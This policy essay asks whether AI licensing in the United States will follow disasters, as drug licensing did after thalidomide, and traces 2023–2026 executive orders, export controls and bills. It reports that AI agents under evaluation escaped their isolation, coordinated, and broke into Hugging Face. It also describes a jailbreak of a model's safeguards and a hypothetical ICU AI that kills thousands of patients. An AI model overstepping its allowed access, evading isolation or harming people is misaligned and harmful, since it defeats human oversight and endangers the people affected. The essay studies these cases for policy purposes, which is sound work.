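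In 2026 the London think tank Chatham House compared three crises to find out what makes reforms last. It chose the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic because they differed in scale and in how governments responded.

The financial crisis produced the most lasting regulation. Assets lost more than $2 trillion in value, and central banks and finance ministries used emergency powers to rescue the financial system. The United States then passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and regulators agreed on international rules, known as Basel III, for how much capital banks must hold. Large banks that pass certain thresholds now automatically face stricter supervision. Chatham House stresses that the crisis mostly strengthened existing institutions. It also notes that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

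WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and cost the British health service £92 million. A researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Afterwards, Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks, but hardly any new international regulation followed, because no international body had the authority or a plan.

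COVID-19 was far deadlier than either. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Yet Chatham House finds little or no lasting international system for handling a similar threat. Governments disagreed about where the virus came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, and the recent Pandemic Agreement leaves important commitments, such as fair access to vaccines, non-binding or undefined.

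Chatham House concludes that the response to the financial crisis succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

- the crisis hurt all the major economies in similar ways
- capable institutions already existed
- people understood and agreed on what had gone wrong
- somebody had the authority to act quickly.

These are sensible conditions, but three cases can't show that all four are necessary. The financial crisis and the pandemic differed on several of them at once, so one can't tell which explains the different outcomes. Chatham House also judges success mainly by whether new institutions and rules followed, and acknowledges that people still dispute how well the financial response worked. None of its three crises led to licensing in the sense of approval before sale.

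Thalidomide is a partial test of Chatham House's conditions, because Chatham House did not use the case to draw them up. Doctors in the United States, Britain and West Germany had the same evidence about what the drug did, so a clearer understanding of the cause can't explain why one country acted sooner. Nor can the severity of the harm, which would predict a different order. Existing institutions and concentrated authority explain the difference better, since the FDA could already hold back a drug nationwide, while West Germany divided the job between a federal office without a veto and state governments that needed proof of harm.

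The American law of 1902 is harder to reconcile with the condition about institutions. The federal government had only a small public health laboratory and no experience of licensing medicines when Congress gave it the task of licensing vaccines and antitoxins. The trade was small enough for one laboratory to inspect the companies involved.

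## AI policy from 2023 to 2026 as a test

Historians mostly remember the disasters that led to laws. Recent AI policy is a useful check because its outcome is still unknown, so nobody could have chosen it for its ending. Since 2023 the United States has had repeated warnings about what AI models could do, several attempts at legislation and, in July 2026, a break-in by AI agents at another company. The test is whether licensing followed each of these. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one country over less than four years, and people reacted to each event with the earlier ones in mind.

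### What counts as strong licensing

It is best to fix the test before looking at the results. A measure counts here as strong licensing if it has four parts:

- companies must test a model before release
- an official has the legal power to refuse release
- the criteria are public
- companies that break the rules face penalties.

The drug law of 1962 passes, although the FDA took until 1969 to define a well-controlled study.

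A capability warning is evidence that an AI model could do serious harm, made public before the model has done any. Such warnings appear every few months, so the table also separates this kind of trigger from near misses and actual harm.

| Date | Trigger | Kind of trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | GPT-4, and warnings from AI executives | Capability warning | Licensing proposals in the Senate; federal reporting rules in October |
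| 2024–26 | No single event | None | EU AI Act; transparency laws in three American states |
| January 2025 | A new president | None | Repeal of the federal reporting rules |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Capability warning | Anthropic limits access; executive order of June 2 |
| June 2026 | A reported way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 | Capability warning | Export controls from June 12 to June 30 |
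| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Capability warning | Limited release on June 26 at the government's request; clearance on July 8 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Actual harm, and a near miss for something worse | New bills; a lawsuit by California in November; no statute |
| September 2026 | Warnings from current and former AI company staff | Capability warning | Senate talks, which stalled; a voluntary accord on September 29 |

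### Proposals without a disaster, 2023–2025

Policymakers in Washington were already discussing AI licensing three years before the break-in. On May 16, 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models. The Judiciary Committee had once handled Kefauver's drug bill. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license companies building such models, but Congress did not enact it.

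On October 30, 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which imposed disclosure requirements on developers of powerful models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. No event in AI prompted the repeal. A president can issue such an order quickly and the next can cancel it just as quickly, whereas the 1962 amendments have remained law under every president since Kennedy.

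State legislatures acted next. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A year later he signed a milder one, Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and lets the state fine them if they don't. Developers still choose their own tests and decide when to release a model. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois, the three states that have passed such laws, all take this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes how California was still working out how to apply its law in November 2026.

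The European Union went further without waiting for a disaster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Act has been in force since August 2024. Developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks but don't need the Commission's approval before release. The Commission can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model. Companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, must show before sale that they meet the Act's requirements, though most can do the assessment themselves. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

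These years fit the claim that strong licensing needs a crisis, because there were plenty of warnings but no disaster, and no strong licensing followed. But this is weak evidence, since legislatures rarely introduce licensing for anything, and three years without a licensing law would be unsurprising on almost any theory. The EU's AI Act also shows how far a legislature can go without a disaster. It meets three parts of the test but does not require approval before release, the part that would cost companies most.

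### Mythos and the June 2 order

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company judged the model too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. No law required this restriction, which was a response to what the model could do rather than to anything it had done.

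The federal government reacted within two months. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces how the announcement led to Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a review process. They would build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". A company could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before showing it to other trusted partners, whom the company and the government would choose together. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that an earlier draft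 allowed up to 90 days, which it notes is longer than a whole product cycle.

All of this was formally voluntary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service accepted this wording and warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the scheme mandatory licensing in all but name. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) read the disclaimer as a rejection of an FDA for AI, but noted that the government was building the benchmark that a compulsory system would need.

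A benchmark is a step towards licensing, because a regulator needs a way to measure a model's danger before it can refuse the model on principled grounds. But this benchmark covered only hacking, and it was secret, whereas a drug company in 1963 could at least read the statute to learn what it had to prove.

### The June 12 export controls

On June 12, ten days after the disclaimer, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a directive under export-control law. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from accessing either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. To comply, Anthropic had to switch both models off for everybody.

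The letter contained no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company described the technique as asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. This had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

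Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check its account because the government published no evidence. The government's side comes mostly from an unnamed official quoted by Axios. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, relays the remarks. The official said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its security systems. If so, officials were more worried about their own defences than about one jailbreak.

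The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known use of export controls of this kind. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, thought the "chaotic" ban might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after eighteen days. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

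By then OpenAI had dropped its plan to make GPT-5.6 generally available on June 26. It released the model that day only to a small group of partners. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, confirms that the government had asked for the limited release. OpenAI told the government who the partners were. Altman publicly called the delay bad news. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

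### Whether this was licensing

The table applies the four-part test to the main measures up to June 2026.

| Measure | Required testing | Power to refuse release | Published criteria | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | Companies report their own tests | No | Yes | For failing to report |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Yes | No, but the Commission can order withdrawal | Yes | Yes |
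| California's law, 2025 | Companies choose their own tests | No | For disclosure only | Yes |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary | No | No, the benchmark is classified | No |
| Export controls of June 12, 2026 | No | Yes, in effect | No | Yes, under export law |

None of them is strong licensing. The June controls gave the government an effective veto, which is the hardest thing to get, but not the testing and public criteria that make a veto predictable.

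They do fit the looser idea of de facto licensing, or control without a statute. Critics with different politics reached this conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued on June 26 that the order had really set up involuntary preapproval and that both companies' experiences had confirmed it. Adam Conner made a similar case for the Center for American Progress, and again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which noted that the government still had not published the framework it had reportedly finished in early August. On August 4, five Democratic senators had also complained of opaque standards in a letter announced in *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

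GPT-5.6 is better evidence for calling it licensing than Fable 5 is. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without permission and the government acted afterwards, which resembles a product recall. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials before the launch, limited the release when they asked, and waited for clearance. It was formally free to refuse, but two weeks earlier it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

Britain began de facto licensing of drugs in 1963, after the thalidomide disaster. The American government gained similar control over AI releases in 2026, after a warning about AI capabilities but before the July break-in. A government can therefore start controlling releases without a visible disaster.

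This is consistent with the claim that strong licensing requires a crisis, because that claim is about legislatures and Congress had passed nothing. But it weakens a common inference from the claim, that an AI company can expect to release what it likes until something terrible happens, since two companies found in June that they could not.

### The July break-in and the new bills

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that the agents had been communicating, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another, and that several hundred of them joined the attack. The attack harmed computer systems, not people. People in AI debates had long used the term "warning shot" for this sort of event, which falls short of a catastrophe but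 makes people take a larger danger seriously.

Members of Congress responded within days. The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with the Democrat Lori Trahan, and its text is dated July 22. Another House bill, unveiled by July 23, would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.

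Obernolte and Trahan could move so fast because most of their text already existed, just as Kefauver's staff had a bill ready in July 1962. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act was the core of a longer draft, without its sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. It kept the requirements for transparency, independent audits and incident reports, an emergency power for the government, and limits on state laws. The article also describes a sudden change of mood, from a week when AI oversight was a fringe issue or a bargaining chip to one when people were arguing about details.

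Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described a bill in October 2025 from Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023. The new bill was narrower and would create a testing programme in the Energy Department to assess risks such as losing control of a model.

### The September push for a vote

None of these bills reached a vote that summer. Pressure rose again in September, after several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their own products might threaten humanity's survival. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their bill. Their letter to congressional leaders cited the hacking by "rogue AI agent swarms" and said that Congress could not put off legislation much longer. Both the employees'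 warnings and the July incident were now adding to the pressure, so one can't say how much came from either.

Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a stronger measure, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

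The people who controlled the agenda were unconvinced. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could "self-police", while Trump called the danger a hoax and said the government already had tremendous power over these companies. Several Republican senators wanted the industry to take the lead. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a weak federal standard that would override state laws.

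In mid-September Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to seek unanimous consent, which a single objection could block, for a small bill that would have required an AI "kill switch" controlled by companies rather than the government. He thought nothing larger could pass before the November elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the main negotiations were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, still had no agreement with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

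On September 29, the day that story appeared, the White House announced an accord with AI companies that contained four commitments and no dates. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the accord as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

### From the elections to December

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July incident, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit doesn't give anybody the power to approve models, but it may still affect legislation if it brings out documents about what OpenAI knew, like the files that later came out about Merrell.

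Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. Bills became more ambitious soon after the elections. On November 19, a bipartisan House group published an outline for one in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff announced another, the MONITOR Act, on December 3 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The next day, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) described the Democrats' wider plans.

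Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared the three main bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how a model would get to market:

- **MONITOR Act.** A company would need approval before releasing a model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
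- **SAFE AI Act.** This is the bill from Jacobs's group, still a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release.
- **Revised FRONTIER Act.** Independent organisations would verify models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.

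Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, partly because it would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. By the test used here, the MONITOR Act is closest to the drug law of 1962, because it would let nothing go on sale without explicit approval. The SAFE AI Act's power to block a release looks more like the FDA's power under the 1938 Act, though the government would be far more involved in the testing. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time when companies release new models every few months.

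The bills' treatment of state laws had also changed. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, while none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The change resembles that of August 1962, when a Senate committee restored provisions it had given up in negotiations. But the AI bills changed after an election as well as an incident, and nobody had yet voted on them.

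The administration was still relying on promises. On December 3 it published deadlines for the accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could legally release a model that its auditor had found unsafe.

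### Whether the measures fit the harm

The government's June controls concerned what customers might do with a model after its release, but the harm in the July incident came from agents that OpenAI itself was testing. A rule requiring approval before release would not by itself have covered that test, just as keeping Kevadon out of pharmacies did not protect the patients who got it through Merrell's supposed trials. The closest equivalent in drug law to a rule covering such tests is the control over experiments that Congress strengthened in 1962.

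Some later proposals address this directly. The SAFE AI Act would require government tests before a company uses a model internally. Under the accord, the companies' controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord matched what went wrong in July better than the other responses did, but nobody could enforce it.

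### Why the government acted in June

National security is the simplest explanation for the government's speed. The order is about hacking, gives the main decision to the NSA and keeps the benchmark classified. Governments have long controlled weapons without waiting for somebody to use them, and Congress required licences for private nuclear reactors before the country had a civilian nuclear industry. The Commerce Department already had export powers, so it needed no new law. If this explanation is right, the June episode is weak evidence of how the government would respond to dangers that don't look like weapons. A model that gave bad medical advice would probably not have prompted the same response.

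A later warning partly tests this explanation. By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had made discoveries that threatened widely used encryption, and the NSA urged immediate upgrades. The White House said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Encryption is as much a matter of national security as hacking, but officials publicly responded by telling people to repair their systems. Officials may therefore seek a veto only when a security concern involves a particular model they can switch off.

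The administration's dispute with Anthropic is another possible explanation for the June action. The Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and was trying in court to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer wrote that it was hard to tell whether the action reflected safety concerns or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. But the dispute alone would not explain why OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 was also restricted, for twelve days compared with Anthropic's eighteen.

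OpenAI kept its model available to some partners, while Anthropic had to withdraw two models from everyone. The official's account suggests a less personal reason for the difference, since Anthropic had refused a request to pause and OpenAI agreed to one. The quarrel may explain why the government was so harsh with Anthropic, but it does not easily explain why the government wanted control over releases at all.

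### Why Congress had not acted by December

Members of Congress themselves cited the elections as the explanation. The House was about to leave for a six-week recess that would last until after election day, and John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, pointed to the shortage of time. But Congress finished the 1962 drug bill on October 4, about a month before that year's midterm elections, so a campaign does not have to prevent a law when leaders want one.

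The larger difference was in the leaders' positions. In August 1962 the president asked for tougher rules and sent amendments to the Senate, while in September 2026 the president called the danger a hoax and the Speaker wanted companies to regulate themselves. Solender also points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even a sympathetic majority would need votes from the other party.

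De facto licensing may also have reduced some of the pressure to legislate. Hawley said it was good that the administration was already doing some testing informally, though he wanted to put "more process" around it. A legislator who thinks officials can already stop a dangerous model has less reason to fight for a new law. Britain took five years to pass a medicines act after setting up its voluntary committee, though the committee's work may also have helped prepare the law.

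It may be too soon to expect a law. In 1962, Kennedy signed the amendments 87 days after Mintz's article appeared. By December 5, 2026, 135 days had passed since July 23, when the break-in was already in the news. But Kefauver's bill had been in Congress for fifteen months when the article appeared, and the committee sent it to the full Senate four days later. No AI bill was that far along in July 2026, and in September none had enough support to reach the floor.

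The other American cases are fairer comparisons on this point. Congress took about nine months to require licenses for vaccines and antitoxins after the deaths in St. Louis, and about eight to pass the 1938 Act after the sulfanilamide poisonings. An AI law signed in March or April 2027 would be as quick. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. If Trump still objects, they will also need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.

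## Does the 1962 pattern carry over to AI?

If Congress passes an AI licensing law in 2027, many people will call the July break-in AI's thalidomide. People were already comparing AI to drugs before the break-in. Some argue that governments should license AI as they license drugs, and others predict that governments will do so only after a disaster. These claims are independent, since drug licensing could be a good model for AI even if no disaster ever led a legislature to adopt it, and a legislature could adopt it after a disaster even if it suited AI badly.

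### The argument from analogy

The prediction needs four premises:

1. The United States adopted strong drug licensing only after disasters.
2. The disasters caused the laws, rather than merely coming at about the same time.
3. AI companies are now in much the same position as drug companies were before those disasters.
4. An AI disaster will come that is bad enough to move legislators but leaves them time to act.

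*Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI, comes closest to setting out the whole argument. It opens in 1937 with Harold Watkins, the chemist who developed Elixir Sulfanilamide. His employer tested the medicine only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The deaths it caused led to the 1938 Act, and then "it took another tragedy" to bring about the 1962 amendments. The plan suggests that the United States may now be in a similar quiet period before an AI disaster, because AI developers also choose their own safety tests.

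Emilia Javorsky writes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that the public scandal over the elixir "converted science into policy". Javorsky is a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of AI. She says, as *Certified Safe* does, that Kelsey rejected thalidomide, but Kelsey never formally did. She also says that Kelsey's work led to the 1962 law, and doesn't mention Kefauver's hearings or his bill. Anyone who knew only this version would naturally conclude that a scandal and an honest official are enough to produce such a law.

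In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning computer scientist who helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said on a podcast that a drug company has to convince the FDA before it sells anything, at a cost of around a billion dollars, and that AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement. He guessed that there might be only a year or two before things got much worse (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). He had just attended a closed briefing for American senators, which left him slightly more hopeful, though he noted that the senators who came were already worried about AI (虎嗅网, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026). His case for making companies convince a regulator before they sell doesn't depend on disasters having played a part in the drug laws.

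None of these people recommends waiting for a disaster, and neither does the lawyer Andrew Tutt, who proposed an FDA for algorithms in 2016. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes Tutt's suggestion that people study the FDA's crises to avoid repeating them. But the advice to wait is common in conversation. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Holly Elmore reports losing count of the people who have said "we just have to hope for warning shots", often people who share Elmore's worries about AI.

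The history of drug law supports the first premise but only partly supports the second, because the news about thalidomide mostly strengthened a bill that already existed. It can't settle the third and fourth premises, which are about AI.

### Thalidomide compared with an AI incident

Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, gives a hypothetical example that is useful for testing the comparison. An AI system controls the machines in many hospitals' intensive care units. It concludes that costs and suffering would be lowest if certain patients were dead, and kills several thousand of them in various ways.

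News of the deaths arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a grieving family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation. Some people start arguing about whether doctors should have kept such patients alive at all.

The table compares this example with the features that helped to make thalidomide politically effective in 1962.

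| Feature | Thalidomide | The hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible injury to identifiable victims | Children with missing limbs | Identifiable victims, but of a kind of death that is common in intensive care |
| One cause that people could trace | A single drug | Apparently unrelated failures at different hospitals |
| An existing agency | The FDA, which had reviewed drugs since 1938 | The FDA for medical devices, but no licensing agency for frontier AI |
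| A bill already drafted | Kefauver's, after fifteen months in Congress | Several by December 2026, none of which had reached a vote |
| A credible official | Kelsey, who had held the drug back | None who had held the system back |
| Harm mostly abroad | Yes | No |

The first two features are connected, because a rare injury is much easier to trace than a common one. McBride became suspicious after delivering three babies with similar deformities. Suppose instead that an intensive care unit treats 1,000 patients a year, of whom 100 normally die, and that an AI causes ten more deaths. Chance alone would move the yearly total up or down by ten or more in about three years out of ten, so nobody there would have much reason to suspect anything.

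If the same thing happened at 300 such hospitals, there would be 3,000 deaths on top of the expected 30,000. Chance would rarely move that total by more than about 330, so anyone who added up the figures would see that something was wrong. But somebody would have to collect them, and even then they wouldn't show whether AI had caused the extra deaths.

A hospital disaster would probably also lead to a law about hospitals. The FDA already approves medical devices that use AI, so Congress could give it more power over those devices and leave other AI models alone. This might be a sensible response to the deaths, but it would not require frontier AI to be licensed. In 1962, the agency that had reviewed the dangerous product was also the natural one to enforce the new law.

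The 1962 amendments were politically easier to pass because most of thalidomide's victims lived abroad. Americans saw the terrible injuries in Europe while their own regulator looked competent, so giving the FDA more power rewarded success. If the FDA had cleared the hospital system itself, Congress would first want to know why, and the agency would be busy defending its record. AI companies also tend to release a model in many countries at once, so a regulator that delayed a model could not count on learning from earlier victims elsewhere.

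Harm to children would come closer to thalidomide in its emotional effect. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a panel at a Dublin conference in June 2026 that discussed which shock might force governments to regulate AI. Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford, pointed to society's very low tolerance for harm to children. But Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute warned that cause and effect are hard to prove. Regulators of social media had needed whistleblowers and companies' internal studies, and a child's private conversations with a chatbot are even harder to study. Even if the cause were proved, the obvious remedy would be rules for children's chatbots.

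So an AI incident is unlikely to share all six features with thalidomide, but it might not need all of them to lead to regulation. Simon MacDougall, who introduced the Dublin panel, observed that the biggest event is not always the one that leads to regulation, and that timing and public pressure matter too. A traceable cause is probably the most necessary feature, because without one legislators would not know what to regulate.

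### What a warning shot would need

In 2026, writers who want to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, asked what an incident would need in order to bring about effective restrictions. They proposed eight conditions:

- It is likely to happen.
- It happens early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
- It is visceral, so that people feel its effects or can easily picture them.
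- It is sudden enough to be experienced as a single moment.
- It is unexpected enough to change people's minds.
- People attribute it to AI, whether or not they are right.
- It turns people against further AI development.
- A suitable policy is ready, with advocates in a position to promote it.

They applied the first seven to several possible incidents. The table gives their main reasons.

| Incident | What would make it effective | What would weaken it |
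|---|---|---|
| A pandemic that somebody caused with AI's help | Enormous harm that nobody could ignore | It would be hard to trace to AI, and people would want AI's help against the disease |
| AI in military command | Armies already use it | Secrecy, gradual adoption and obvious military benefits |
| Armed robots used against civilians | Frightening pictures | People might blame the police or the robots' makers, and robots also spare soldiers' lives |
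| Drones with far better AI-written software | Military leaders might grasp the danger | They might respond by buying more AI |
| A cyberattack on vital services | It is plausible, disrupts daily life and may be traceable | Repeated attacks could come to seem normal, and companies would offer AI as the defence |

The pandemic case shows most clearly how a disaster could fail as a warning. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, and nobody has established where the 1918 influenza began. To show that AI had helped somebody make a virus, investigators would probably need records of that person's conversations with a model. The company might not have kept those records, or might prefer to hide them. A careful culprit could also have divided the work among several accounts and models.

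Past cyberattacks seem to have drawn attention more for the ordinary inconvenience they caused than for their technical skill. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which runs an American fuel pipeline. They never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down and drivers queued for petrol.

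The writers concluded that there may well be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response, and that nobody should wait for one. These are judgements, and the thalidomide case gives some reason to question them.

The essential facts about thalidomide had been available for months before Mintz's article, so the suddenness of a crisis depends partly on what journalists and politicians do with the facts. Americans in 1962 wanted new drugs that they could trust, and that was enough to strengthen licensing without the public turning against medicine. An incident that made people want safer AI might likewise lead to licensing, though that would not satisfy anyone who wanted development to stop.

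The essayist Gwern points out that the term "warning shot" is circular in practice. People say they will take a risk seriously once there has been a warning shot, but they count an event as a warning shot only if it persuades them.

People may also take the warning seriously but draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy mistake that humans could survive and learn from, so a survivable disaster would almost certainly involve a much weaker AI. If a terrorist used that AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build better defences.

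Elmore proposes explaining the danger to people in advance. In Elmore's view, an incident works as a warning if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. ChatGPT served as such a warning for Elmore, who had studied why machines might never hold a conversation and who left another field to found PauseAI US a few months after its release. Someone without that background might have found ChatGPT surprising but kept the same plans.

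This is plausible, but a shared understanding may be harder to create now than in 1962. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the concern that algorithms now show political groups separate versions of the news. A single front-page story might no longer reach everyone whose opinion matters.

### Whether leaders would act without a disaster

Some people who share these fears think it is a mistake to look for a warning shot, and that thalidomide is the wrong kind of comparison. Politicians could wait for a drug disaster before acting because a bad sleeping pill was unlikely to kill them or remove them from power, whereas a powerful AI might do either. They argue that leaders who understood this would prepare for the threat in advance, as governments do for war.

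Their example is nuclear weapons. Governments saw how destructive these weapons could be before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, although they disagreed about the details.

The example supports only part of the argument, that leaders can take a danger seriously on scientific advice alone. The American government responded to that advice by building the bomb as fast as it could, in case Germany built one first, and the disagreement over details prevented disarmament. A leader who becomes convinced that AI could decide who holds power may likewise fear for their own position and choose to build it first instead of licensing it.

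Governments might also act early in a less dramatic way. Foundation for American Innovation's *Leviathan Waking* (2026) describes an imaginary country with a large drug industry and no FDA, whose officials boast that they will never license drugs. One company announces that it may have a cure for a major cancer, but that a slightly higher dose would be lethal. It releases the drug only to selected patients. The alarmed government offers to review companies' safety data before release, and insists that the review is voluntary. The company then releases its drug without accepting the offer.

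The story is a thinly disguised account of the Mythos affair, so it isn't independent evidence. It does explain how a company's warning can alarm officials before anybody is hurt. Doing nothing is awkward for a government when the company has admitted that its product is dangerous, and a voluntary scheme looks foolish once a company ignores it. The real government turned to export controls at that point, so early action doesn't have to be a licensing law.

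### Waiting and preparing

The advice to wait depends on the fourth premise, that the first serious disaster will leave people able to respond. In 1937 the FDA recovered all but about six gallons of the elixir. A drug company can stop production, and patients can throw away their tablets. Javorsky asks how anybody would recall "bytes". A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't retrieve one that thousands of people have downloaded or that a foreign government has stolen. Carpenter and Ezell, who favour learning gradually from lighter rules, concede that this approach is flawed because the worst harms might be hard to escape once they have happened.

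Waiting for a disaster to prompt AI licensing works only if several things go right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70 percent chance that a serious but limited disaster comes before an irreversible one. If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that investigators trace it to AI in time, then a 50 percent chance that the legislature adopts strong licensing, and finally a 50 percent chance that the law addresses the real danger. The chance that waiting works is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about one in ten.

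Preparation could improve the last three steps. If it raised each to 80 percent, the overall chance would be about 36 percent. But success would still depend on the limited disaster coming first. To reduce the risk of an irreversible disaster, a government would have to restrict something beforehand.

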